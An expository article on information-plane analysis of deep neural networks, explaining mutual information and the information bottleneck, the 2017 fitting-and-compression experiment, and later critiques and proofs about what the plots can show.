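# Information-plane analysis of deep neural networks: what it can and cannot show about learned representations

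## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and the information plane

An information plane is a chart that shows each layer of a neural network as a point. The point's horizontal position is the amount of information the layer carries about the network's input, and its vertical position is the amount it carries about the correct answer, both measured in bits. The points move as the network trains, and researchers try to interpret their paths.

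The information plane grew out of the information bottleneck, a 1999 method for compressing data. It became widely known in machine learning after *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that networks first fit their labels and then discard surplus information about the input. Researchers have disputed that finding ever since, and much of the dispute is about what the plane's two axes measure.

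### Layers, activations and training

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a prediction by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed activation function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations. The activation function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and flattens at both ends. ReLU, the other common choice in this literature, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

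Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network by measuring its prediction error on a small random batch of examples, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error, and repeating with another batch. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

X is the input, Y is its correct label, and T is the layer's representation, the vector of activations that one layer produces. With the weights fixed, T depends on X, so T is a random variable when the input is drawn at random. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat the whole layer as one variable instead of studying it neuron by neuron. Each layer therefore gives a single point on the information plane, however many neurons it has.

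### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded information theory to deal with an engineering problem, how to reproduce at one place a message that someone has selected at another. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X, and the base-2 logarithm gives the entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the outcome. A variable with eight equally likely values has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

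Suppose an observer now learns the value of T. The uncertainty about X that remains, on average, is the conditional entropy H(X|T). Mutual information is the size of the drop:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ]

The second form compares how often x and t occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit Shannon with the idea in a different form and Robert Fano with this one. According to the notes, mutual information is symmetric, so T carries as much information about X as X does about T. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. For variables with finitely many values, it never exceeds the entropy of either one.

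One special case comes up constantly. If the network is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same activations for the same input, then knowing X leaves no doubt about T. With a finite set of inputs, H(T|X) is then zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the representation itself. A layer carries a lot of information about the input if it gives many different activation vectors for different inputs, and little if it gives the same vector for many of them. (For continuous variables an integral replaces the sum, and the result can be infinite. That possibility causes a good deal of trouble for real networks.)

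Mutual information also ignores relabelling. For any invertible functions f and g,

I(f(X); g(T)) = I(X;T)

Doubling every activation in a layer, rotating the activation vectors or swapping neurons leaves mutual information unchanged. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby regard this as a reason to use it, since networks with quite different architectures can be plotted on one chart. They also acknowledge a drawback. Randomly reassigning the names of the inputs leaves mutual information unchanged too, so by itself it cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. It also does not depend on the distance between activation vectors, so two that differ only in the ninth decimal place count as different just as two that are far apart do.

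### Why later layers cannot know more

The label, the input and the layers of an ordinary feed-forward network form a chain:

Y – X – T₁ – T₂ – … 

The chain is a Markov chain, which means that each variable depends on the variables to its left only through the one immediately before it. When the network makes a prediction, it receives X but not Y, and each layer after the first receives only the previous layer's output.

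The data processing inequality applies to any such chain. It states that further processing of a variable cannot add information about its source, so I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁). The inequality follows from writing the information that T₁ and T₂ together carry about X in two ways. This information equals I(X;T₁), because T₂ adds nothing about X once T₁ is known. It also equals I(X;T₂) plus whatever T₁ adds once T₂ is known. That addition cannot be negative, so I(X;T₂) cannot exceed I(X;T₁).

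Applied along the whole network, the theorem orders the layers on both axes:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

The data processing inequality also gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T) for every layer, so no point can lie above the diagonal of the information plane. If the plotted values are correct, successive layers of a network run from the upper right towards the lower left, and later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost.

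This ordering compares different layers at one moment in training. It does not restrict how a single layer's point moves from one epoch to the next, because training replaces the map from X to T with another map. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, points out that residual connections break the chain that the ordering depends on. They carry activations past one or more layers, so a later layer can hold information that a bypassed layer lacks. The theorem applies to true mutual information values, but the plots show estimates, which can violate the ordering. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reports that several research groups found such violations in their plots.

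### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addresses the problem of deciding what to keep when compressing data. A recording of speech contains far more bits than a transcript of the words, so most of the recording can be discarded if only the words matter. Rate-distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, requires the engineer to decide in advance which errors matter by choosing a distortion function, and nobody knows the right choice for speech. The paper proposes using a second variable, Y, to determine which information is relevant. Y is the transcript if the aim is speech recognition and the speaker's identity if the aim is to recognise the speaker, so the relevant features of the same recording differ between the two tasks.

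The problem is then to find a representation T of X that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The choice is over all rules for assigning a T to each X, including random ones. The number β, which is zero or positive, is the maximum number of extra bits about the input that are worth keeping for one more bit about the label. At β = 0, label information has no weight, and the best rule maps every input to the same T. As β grows, the best representation becomes finer. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, state the same problem as minimizing I(X;T) while keeping I(T;Y) above a chosen threshold. They add that Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed it in 1975 for a different purpose.

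Tishby and colleagues also derived the form that a solution must take. In bits, it is

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D(x,t)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, and D(x,t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the label probabilities for input x are from those for representation t. An input is therefore likely to be assigned to a representation whose label probabilities are close to its own. Two inputs with identical label probabilities have the same assignment probabilities, however different they look. The label probabilities for t depend in turn on which inputs are assigned to it, so one solves the equation by repeated substitution. This procedure converges, but not necessarily to the best solution.

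Solving the problem for every β and plotting the results gives the information curve, in a plane that the 1999 paper already calls the "information plane". No representation of X can lie above the curve. It rises from the origin, and where it bends smoothly its slope at the solution for β is 1/β. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) describes how the best encoding can preserve more relevant information when the limit on how much of the signal one may encode is loosened. It treats variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, for which the solution is known. For complicated distributions, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy judge the problem seemingly impossible to solve, even numerically, and more so when only samples are available. So for most real data, nobody can draw the curve and use it to judge how close a real network comes to the optimum.

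### Minimal sufficient statistics

The information bottleneck is related to an older idea in statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic T is any function of the data X, and it is sufficient for Y if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The full data set is trivially sufficient. A minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic, which makes it the coarsest summary that loses no information about Y. For a hundred tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic for the bias, and the order of the tosses adds no information about it.

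Exact sufficiency is a strict requirement. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that, outside the exponential families of distributions, the dimension of a sufficient statistic depends on the sample size. The bottleneck relaxes the requirement by allowing T to depend on X partly at random and to keep only some of the information about Y. Alomrani notes that as β goes to infinity, the problem again becomes finding a minimal sufficient statistic.

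### A three-bit example

Let X be a string of three bits, with all eight strings equally likely, and let the label Y be the first bit. Then H(X) = 3 bits, H(Y) = 1 bit and I(X;Y) = 1 bit. The table gives the positions of some possible representations in the information plane. The last two columns give the bottleneck objective for a low and a high value of β; lower values of the objective are better.

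| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = ½ | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| First two bits | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the same value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, an observer who sees the first two bits still has to guess the third, so 1 of the 3 bits of uncertainty about X remains and I(X;T) = 3 − 1 = 2. The label Y is the first bit, which the observer sees, so no uncertainty about Y remains and I(T;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1. A representation that keeps only the second bit reduces the uncertainty about X by 1 bit but gives no information about Y, so a classifier that sees only this representation can do no better than a coin toss.

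The first three rows are all sufficient, and the first bit is the minimal sufficient statistic because it is the only one of the three that can be computed from either of the others. If a network's input layer passed on all three bits, its first hidden layer kept two and its second kept one, the network would trace a path straight to the left, from (3,1) through (2,1) to (1,1).

The example also shows the effect of invariance. If a layer stores whether the first two bits differ, along with the second bit, instead of the two bits themselves, the point stays at (2,1) because the original bits can be recovered from the new pair. But neither number in the pair carries any information about the label by itself, and no weighted sum of them with a single cut-off reproduces it. The label is therefore harder for the next layer to compute from this code than from the plain bits, although both codes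 share a point.

The information curve for this problem has a corner. If T copies the first bit with probability α and is otherwise blank, its point is (α, α), so varying α from 0 to 1 traces the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). Beyond (1,1) the curve is flat, because the label contains only one bit of information. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that the curve has this shape whenever the label is a function of the input, with the corner at H(Y). Every finite β above 1 therefore selects the corner, every β below 1 selects the constant representation, and at β = 1 all the points on the diagonal tie. (The paper multiplies I(X;T) by β instead, so its values are the reciprocals of these.) Changing β does not move the solution gradually along the curve the way it would if the curve bent smoothly.

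The corner also appears in realistic problems, where the label is often a function of the input. In many classification tasks each image has one correct class, and in most training sets each input occurs only once and so has only one label. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the result holds approximately when the label is nearly a function of the input. They also concluded that if the final prediction is almost always right, every earlier layer must carry almost all of the label information, because a later layer cannot contain more of it than an earlier one. The layers of an accurate classifier must therefore sit at almost the same height in the information plane, and can differ only in how far to the left they lie.

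### From the bottleneck to deep networks

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the information bottleneck to deep networks. Whereas prediction error describes only a network's output, mutual information gives each hidden layer coordinates, which can be compared with the information curve, the best that any representation could do. They proposed that a good layer keeps I(T;Y) as high as possible while retaining as little information as possible about the previous layer. They also conjectured that layers are best placed just past certain critical values of β, at which the optimal representation splits into a more detailed one.

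Tishby and Zaslavsky based their case for compression on the error that comes from estimating I(T;Y) with a finite sample. An earlier theorem bounds this error for n examples. The bound grows in proportion to the number of values T can take and shrinks with the square root of n. They replaced the number of values with 2^I(X;T), an effective count that they stated without proof, and concluded that a network must compress its input to generalise, that is, to perform well on data outside the training set.

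The paper's diagram of layers descending through the plane shows a hypothesised path, not a measured one, and Tishby and Zaslavsky wrote that they had no reason to expect the training algorithms of the time to reach the optimum. Ordinary training also addresses only half of the bottleneck objective. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving a low probability to the correct class. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that lowering this loss raises a guaranteed minimum for I(T;Y) at the last hidden layer. The loss has no term that rewards a low I(X;T), so if layers do move to the left during training, the cause must be something other than the stated objective.

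### How to draw the plot

Finding out whether they do requires a measurement, and the procedure is the same in outline across the literature.

1. Choose the data. A set of N distinct inputs, each equally likely, has an entropy of log₂ N bits, which fixes the right-hand edge of the plot: 4,096 inputs give 12 bits. Ten equally common classes put the top edge at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The choice between training data and held-out data matters too. Geiger notes that overfitting can appear on held-out data as a late fall in the estimate of I(T;Y).
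2. Train the network, and at each epoch, or at selected epochs, hold the weights fixed, run all the chosen inputs through and record the activations of every layer.
3. For each layer, estimate I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from the recorded activations. The simplest estimator cuts the range of each activation into bins, treats all values in a bin as equal and counts how often each pattern of bins occurs. The width of the bins can change the picture completely.
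4. Plot the two numbers as a point for each layer and epoch, usually with colour for the epoch. Joining one layer's points across epochs gives its path through training; joining all the layers at one epoch shows their order.

In the three-bit problem, a layer might at first pass on only the second bit, then the first two bits, and finally only the first. Its path then runs from (1,0) to (2,1) to (1,1). Researchers call the rise of I(T;Y) from 0 to 1 a fitting phase and the later fall of I(X;T) from 2 to 1 a compression phase. Both coordinates are exact here because there are only eight inputs and the layer outputs bits, but for a layer of real-valued activations they are estimates.

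## The 2017 experiment and its claims

To test whether layers move to the left, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a problem small enough to enumerate completely. Its input is a string of 12 bits, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 inputs, all equally likely. They could run every input through a network at any stage of training and count what came out, which nobody can do with photographs or text.

### The task

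Each of the 12 input bits corresponds to one of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so an input is a pattern of marked and unmarked points. The label depends only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. This symmetry divides the 4,096 patterns into 64 groups, and all the patterns in a group have the same label probabilities. Knowing the group is therefore as useful for predicting the label as knowing the pattern, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby identify the grouping as the minimal sufficient statistic for rules of this kind. The group carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 of the input's 12 bits, so a network could discard at least 6 bits without losing any information about the label.

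To produce the labels, they computed a number f(x) from each pattern and compared it with a threshold θ. They then softened the rule, so that chance plays a part in the labels of patterns near the threshold:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(f(x) − θ)))

They chose the threshold θ to make the two labels about equally common, which puts H(Y) at about 1 bit, and made the slope γ steep enough for I(X;Y) to be about 0.99 bits. The label is therefore almost a function of the input. Softening the threshold rounds off the corner that the information curve would have under a strict rule, and makes the label probabilities reflect how far each input lies from the threshold.

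### The networks and the measurement

The networks were tiny. Most had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, but those used for the averaged paths had 12 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 neurons, and a single output. The hidden neurons used tanh, and the output used a sigmoid, a similar S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks with SGD and the cross-entropy loss for up to 10,000 epochs, without explicit regularisation (an added penalty to keep the weights small or the representation simple). They repeated each training run 50 times, with new random initial weights and a new random training sample each time.

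The 2017 experiment used a binning estimator that divided activations between −1 and 1 into 30 equal bins, each about 0.07 wide. Because the experiment ran all 4,096 inputs, the calculation has no sampling error, and the plotted I(X;T) is the entropy of the bin patterns. The bins are only part of the measurement, however, because the network computes with the unbinned activations.

They calculated I(T;Y) over all 4,096 inputs too, using the true rule instead of the training labels. The vertical axis therefore reflects performance on both seen and unseen inputs. When the training sample contains 85% of the patterns, this is a fairly easy test of generalisation, because only about 614 inputs are new. Groups have 64 members on average, so nearly all of the new inputs are rotated or mirrored copies of training inputs.

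### Fitting, then compression

Before training, the random weights of the first layers preserve most of the information about both the input and the label, while the deeper layers preserve much less. During the first few hundred epochs, I(T;Y) rises in every layer. I(X;T) then falls slowly for the rest of training, and with a large training sample I(T;Y) mostly continues to rise. If this decline starts at about epoch 350 of 10,000, the initial fitting phase takes up less than 4% of the training time.

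The 50 networks started from different weights and saw different samples, yet their layers followed similar paths and finished near the same points. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used this similarity to justify averaging over the networks. They found the same two phases, with faster compression, for a second rule that has no rotational symmetry. This rule was the committee machine, a standard test problem in which several simple units vote on the label.

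Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby expected the fitting phase but not the compression phase, which the loss does not reward. They found no sign that weights were shrinking or connections disappearing. The weight norms grew considerably during training, which turned out to matter because large weights push tanh neurons towards the flat ends of their range.

The amount of training data affected the compression phase much more than the fitting phase. With 5% of the patterns (about 205 inputs), the fitting phase looked much as it did with 85%. But as I(X;T) fell during compression, I(T;Y) fell too, so the networks lost information about the labels. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe this as overfitting and attribute it largely to the compression phase, which simplifies the representation but also removes relevant information. Stopping training early would avoid it. In this experiment, compression accompanied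 better generalisation when data were plentiful but worse generalisation when they were scarce.

A further comparison covered fully trained networks whose training samples ranged from 3% to 85% of the patterns. More data increased the layers' information about the label, I(T;Y), but in the middle layers it also increased information about the input, I(X;T). The authors attribute the second increase to larger samples making more details of the input relevant to the label. So even in the original results, a lower I(X;T) does not by itself indicate a better network.

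### From noisy gradients to compression

To explain the second phase, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked at the gradients that SGD uses to update the weights. For every layer and epoch, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average gradient divided by the size of its variation between batches of examples. Early in training, in what they call the drift phase, the average was much larger than the variation and the weights moved steadily in one direction. At about epoch 350, the variation became larger than the average, and the diffusion phase began. The layers turned left in the information plane at about the same epoch.

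Their argument from the noise to the compression has five steps.

1. Once the network has fitted most of its training examples, the average gradient is close to zero. Individual batches still push the weights in various directions.
2. The weights therefore wander at random, like a speck of dust in water, except that the gradient pushes them back whenever the training error grows.
3. Given enough time, such a random walk spreads out over the weight settings that keep the error low. The distribution of the weights then has the highest entropy that the training error permits.
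4. The random changes to the weights blur whatever the label does not depend on, so the uncertainty about the input that remains when one knows the layer, H(X|T), also rises to its maximum.
5. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), and H(X) stays at 12 bits, I(X;T) has to fall.

Steps 1 and 5 are safe, but step 4 is weak. The entropy of the weights describes how widely they vary over many possible training runs, whereas H(X|T) describes what one network with fixed weights does to its inputs, so the entropy of the weights can rise without H(X|T) rising. The 2017 paper does not derive this step and defers a rigorous analysis to other work.

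Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, included one, written with Tishby and Amichai Painsky. It splits the weights into the part that the network has learned by the end of the drift phase and the random part that has accumulated since. What the learned part passes on to the next layer counts as signal, and what the random part passes on counts as noise. For very wide layers, and under some assumptions about independence, both are approximately Gaussian, and the standard formula for a noisy channel limits the information that passes from one layer to the next to

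½ Σ log₂(1 + Aᵢ/λᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the strength of the signal in direction i, and λᵢ is the strength of the accumulated randomness in that direction. λᵢ keeps growing in directions that do not affect the training error, so their terms shrink towards zero. The gradient limits λᵢ in directions that do affect the error, which preserves the information there.

At any moment of training, the weights are fixed numbers and the same input always produces the same activations, so the random part of the weights is not noise. The formula suits an observer who knows only the learned part of the weights, whereas the information plane describes a network whose weights are all known. A falling upper limit also does not prove that the quantity it bounds falls.

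The evidence from timing has a similar gap. Shwartz-Ziv trained networks with different batch sizes and recorded when compression started and when the signal-to-noise ratio changed fastest. The two times had a roughly linear relationship, which is better evidence than a single coincidence at epoch 350. But both events could happen because the training error stops falling quickly, and batch size also affects when that happens.

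A low signal-to-noise ratio does not show that noise is moving the weights. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) point out that one can calculate the same ratio for a network that trains on all its data at once, by splitting the data into batches only for the measurement. The ratio then reflects how much the gradients vary between batches, although this variation never affects the training.

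### Why more layers should help

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the purpose of hidden layers is to speed up compression, which would otherwise be slow. They trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns, again 50 times each. The first hidden layer had 12 neurons, and each additional one had 2 fewer. The network with one hidden layer did not reach a high I(T;Y) even after 10,000 epochs, while the output layer of the network with six had all the label information within 400. Networks with five or six hidden layers also reached their final positions in half as many epochs as networks with four. Layers near the output compressed first, and the earlier ones followed. In the three deepest networks, the first hidden layer stayed in the upper right corner of the plane and kept nearly all the information about the input.

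The theoretical argument starts from a property of simple diffusion: entropy grows only with the logarithm of time. Each additional bit of compression therefore multiplies the time needed by a constant factor. Suppose, for illustration, that removing b bits takes 2^b units of time. A single layer that has to remove 10 bits needs 1,024 units. Five layers that remove 2 bits each need 5 × 4 = 20 units in total, even if they work one after another. In general, for K layers that remove ΔI₁, ΔI₂ and so on,

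2^(ΔI₁ + ΔI₂ + … + ΔI_K) ≫ 2^ΔI₁ + 2^ΔI₂ + … + 2^ΔI_K

so the saving is exponential in the number of layers if they share the work equally. The cost of each epoch grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

The thesis contains a weaker version of the claim. Shwartz-Ziv predicts a speedup of at least K², which becomes exponential only if the diffusion is "ultra-slow", meaning that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of time. On the 12-bit task, he found that the number of training steps needed for 98% accuracy fell by a factor of about K^1.8, so five layers were about 19 times as fast as one. This speedup is large, but slightly below the predicted minimum and far from exponential.

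These experiments are also doubtful evidence about compression. The six-layer network had all the label information at its output by epoch 400, when diffusion had only just begun, according to the paper. Most of its advantage over the shallow network must therefore have arisen during fitting. Each extra layer also added neurons and weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of size.

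### How close the layers came to the bottleneck curve

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested whether trained layers are optimal in the information bottleneck sense by comparing them with the information curve, which they could calculate because the task had only 4,096 inputs and known label probabilities. For each layer, they put the label probabilities p(y|t) for its binned activations into the bottleneck formula for p(t|x), the optimal assignment of inputs to representations. They then found the β at which this optimal assignment was closest to the layer's actual one. All five plotted layers lay very near the curve, and the curve's slope at each point agreed with the fitted β, which decreased from the first layers to the last. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the layers satisfy the bottleneck equations within numerical precision.

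Lying close to the curve is less demanding than it sounds, because the label in this task is almost a function of the input. A representation that records only the more probable label for each input needs at most 1 bit and, with I(X;Y) at 0.99 bits, carries at least about 0.95 bits of label information. (If the input leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label, the more probable label is wrong at most 0.5% of the time, so knowing it leaves at most about 0.045 bits of uncertainty.) Beyond 1 bit on the horizontal axis, the curve is therefore nearly flat and can rise by only about 0.04 bits. Any layer that keeps almost all the label information lies just below it, whether the layer holds 2 bits about the input or 12, even though most of those 12 bits are not needed for the label.

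The agreement between the slopes and the fitted values of β is a separate result that height alone does not explain. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not know why different layers stop at different points. They suggested that diffusion slows down near the critical values of β, where the optimal representation splits, but left this for later work. If correct, it would support the conjecture that Tishby and Zaslavsky had made two years earlier.

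### Four claims

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby presented all this as one theory, but it contains four claims, and any one of them can be false without all the others being false.

1. **Two phases exist.** Training first raises I(T;Y) and then lowers I(X;T), and this is a general property of deep networks trained with SGD. Networks that learn well without a compression phase would count against it.
2. **Compression causes generalisation.** The authors wrote that they believed compression to be largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. To test this, one has to vary compression and see whether performance on new data follows. Finding the two together in one set of networks is not enough.
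3. **Gradient noise causes compression.** Training on the whole training set at every step removes the batch-to-batch noise. If I(X;T) still falls by a similar amount, the noise was not needed.
4. **Layers reach the bottleneck optimum.** Trained layers lie on the information curve or very close to it, each at its own value of β. Testing this requires a task for which someone can calculate the curve, and preferably one where the curve is not nearly flat.

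Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed the first three claims. They found no compression phase when they replaced tanh with ReLU, and similar compression whether they trained on the full batch or with stochastic gradient descent.

The 2017 paper was more cautious in some places than in others about how far its findings generalize. It noted that the two phases needed verification on larger problems and left the estimation of mutual information on them to later work. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, it measured only the gradients. It found the change from drift to diffusion and argued that this was enough for compression to occur, which assumes the third claim instead of testing it. Its main conclusion was that compression and convergence to the optimum can explain the success of deep learning if the findings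 hold for general networks and tasks. Elsewhere it expressed conviction that the findings were general and expected even sharper transitions in larger networks.

They also concluded that trying to interpret single neurons or weights can be meaningless, because different training runs gave very different weights but nearly the same points in the plane, and neurons in the same layer had almost uncorrelated incoming weights. The conclusion does not follow. As the three-bit example showed, two layers can share a point while arranging their information quite differently, and people who interpret neurons want to know how the information is arranged.

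The two-phase account is still in use. *Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), a paper on networks that solve differential equations, describes fitting and diffusion as the typical course of learning and attributes the ability to generalise to the diffusion phase. The Bolzano lecture notes cover both the two phases and the objections to them.

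## What can be proved about mutual information in a deterministic network

The plots of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby show I(X;T) falling over thousands of epochs. Proofs partly settle whether the true value can fall in a deterministic network, and the answer depends on how the inputs are modelled. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;T) is infinite for almost all weights in many common networks. If they are the finitely many examples in a dataset, I(X;T) is almost always the same constant in every layer at every epoch. Geiger describes both cases and calls estimating I(X;T) in such a network "problematic, if not futile".

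### Continuous inputs

Let X be a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and let T = X/2. This is a layer with a single neuron, a weight of ½ and no activation function. Written in binary, T always has 0 as its first digit after the point, and every later digit is a fair coin toss. Someone who reads T to k digits therefore learns k − 1 bits about X. Rounding T is further processing, so by the data processing inequality the unrounded T carries at least as much:

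I(X;T) ≥ k − 1 for every k

No finite number satisfies this for every k, so I(X;T) is infinite.

The information is infinite for any nonzero weight and falls to 0 only when the weight is exactly 0. With a weight of one millionth, for example, the first 19 digits of T are always 0, but infinitely many informative digits follow. Shrinking the activations towards a point, which is called geometric compression, therefore removes no information here.

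Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the same thing happens in networks of any depth. Their theorem has conditions on the input, the activation function and the weights:

- At least part of the input distribution is continuous, with a density that is continuous on a closed and bounded region.
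- The activation function either has a continuous derivative that is positive everywhere, or is bi-Lipschitz, which means that it stretches or shrinks the distance between any two numbers by no more than a fixed factor.
- The weights can be almost anything. The exceptions, such as all weights being 0, take up zero volume in the space of possible weights.

If the input X has a continuous distribution, its mutual information with a layer's output, I(X;T), is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the activation function is bi-Lipschitz or has a continuous, positive derivative everywhere. Tanh and the sigmoid have such a derivative. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, is bi-Lipschitz. ReLU and step functions meet neither condition.

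The proof uses the information dimension of a variable, which is the rate at which its entropy grows as it is measured more finely. A number uniform on [0,1] gains one bit for each extra binary digit, so its dimension is 1. A vector of 784 independent such numbers has dimension 784. For almost all weight matrices, the dimension after a layer is at least the width of the narrowest layer so far, counting the input, and the permitted activation functions do not change it. The dimension of T is therefore at least 1, even after a layer with one neuron, so measuring T more finely keeps adding bits. Once X is known, however, T is a single point and finer measurement adds no bits, so the mutual information between X and T is infinite.

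Saxe and colleagues had already noted that I(X;T) is infinite when T has a continuous distribution, but many layers do not meet that condition. The theorem also covers the case where a network feeds two inputs into ten neurons, so that the activation vectors lie on a two-dimensional surface in a ten-dimensional space and have no density there.

ReLU needs separate treatment because it sends a whole range of inputs to zero. Amjad and Geiger give an example built from two ReLU neurons:

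T = ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − b)

The output T is 0 for inputs up to a, rises until a + b, and is constant after that. Suppose the inputs are equally likely to fall between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. If a = b = 0.3, the slope lies in the gap between the two ranges, so T takes only two values and I(X;T) is exactly 1 bit. If a is reduced to 0.1, the slope covers part of the lower range and I(X;T) is infinite.

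Goldfeld and Polyanskiy list ReLU among the degenerate cases without this qualification. They are right for most practical purposes, because I(X;T) is infinite whenever a ReLU layer's output varies smoothly over a continuous range of inputs with positive probability. But I(X;T) can be finite for a ReLU layer without the exceptional weights that a tanh layer would need.

Estimators still return finite numbers for these layers because they bin the activations or add noise to them. Amjad and Geiger point out that such estimators are valid only if the true mutual information is finite. When it is infinite, the estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information.

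### A finite dataset

One can avoid the infinity by defining X as a random draw from N distinct, equally likely samples, with an entropy of log₂ N bits. If all N samples have different activation vectors, anyone who sees T can identify the sample, no uncertainty about X remains, and

I(X;T) = log₂ N

This holds at every epoch at which the activation vectors differ, so there is nothing left for training to compress.

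Geiger explains that almost all weights keep the samples distinct. Take one tanh neuron and two different inputs. Their weighted sums agree only if the weights lie exactly on a certain plane, which has zero volume in the space of all weights. The 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task form about 8.4 million pairs and so exclude 8.4 million planes, but these still have zero volume together. Tanh gives different outputs for different sums, so the inputs remain distinct, and the argument can start again at the next layer. (With ReLU, two inputs that switch off every neuron in a layer do end up with the same activations.)

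For the 2017 networks, I(X;T) is therefore 12 bits in every hidden layer, from the random initial weights to the last epoch. If T identifies the input, it also carries all the information that the input has about the label, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), or about 0.99 bits. In the true information plane for this experiment, every layer stays at (12, 0.99) throughout training, so neither a fitting phase nor a compression phase is possible. The movement in the published plots depends on the 30 bins.

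The same argument applies to the distribution of all possible digital images, because it is also discrete. For images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, the entropy is at most 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits. The entropy of handwritten digits, for example, is unknown but much smaller. As long as the network keeps different images distinct, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the images, whatever the weights.

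Amjad and Geiger studied training a deterministic network to minimise the bottleneck objective directly. With finitely many inputs, I(X;T) changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing the same activations. It is therefore a step function of the weights, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it to update the weights.

All this assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a computer rounds both tanh(10) and tanh(11) to exactly 1, though the true values differ by about four parts in a billion. A layer can therefore give two different inputs the same output, but only if every neuron in the layer rounds to the same value for both.

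### Information about the label

Unlike I(X;T), I(T;Y) is always finite, because it cannot exceed H(Y), which is at most log₂ M bits for M classes. It can also change during training when the inputs are continuous. Suppose an input consists of two independent numbers between 0 and 1, the label records whether the first is above ½, and a layer has one tanh neuron. If the neuron weights only the second number, I(T;Y) is 0. If it weights only the first, I(T;Y) is 1 bit. I(X;T) is infinite in both cases. A fitting phase can therefore reflect a real change in mutual information even in a network where a compression phase cannot.

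Fano's inequality connects I(T;Y) to accuracy. Let P be the probability that a prediction computed from T is wrong. Then

H(Y|T) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1)

where h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The right-hand side allows for two kinds of uncertainty. Finding out whether the prediction is wrong takes at most h(P) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, the label is one of the M − 1 other classes. Subtracting both terms from H(Y) gives the least label information that a layer can have:

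I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(P) − P log₂(M − 1)

For ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits, and the minimum depends on the error rate as follows.

| Error rate | Minimum I(T;Y) in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 2.54 |
| 5% | 2.88 |
| 1% | 3.21 |
| 0% | 3.32 |

A network with 5% error must have at least 2.88 bits of label information in every layer that its predictions pass through. Kolchinsky and colleagues used the result in the bottom row to derive that the layers of an accurate classifier have equal heights in the information plane.

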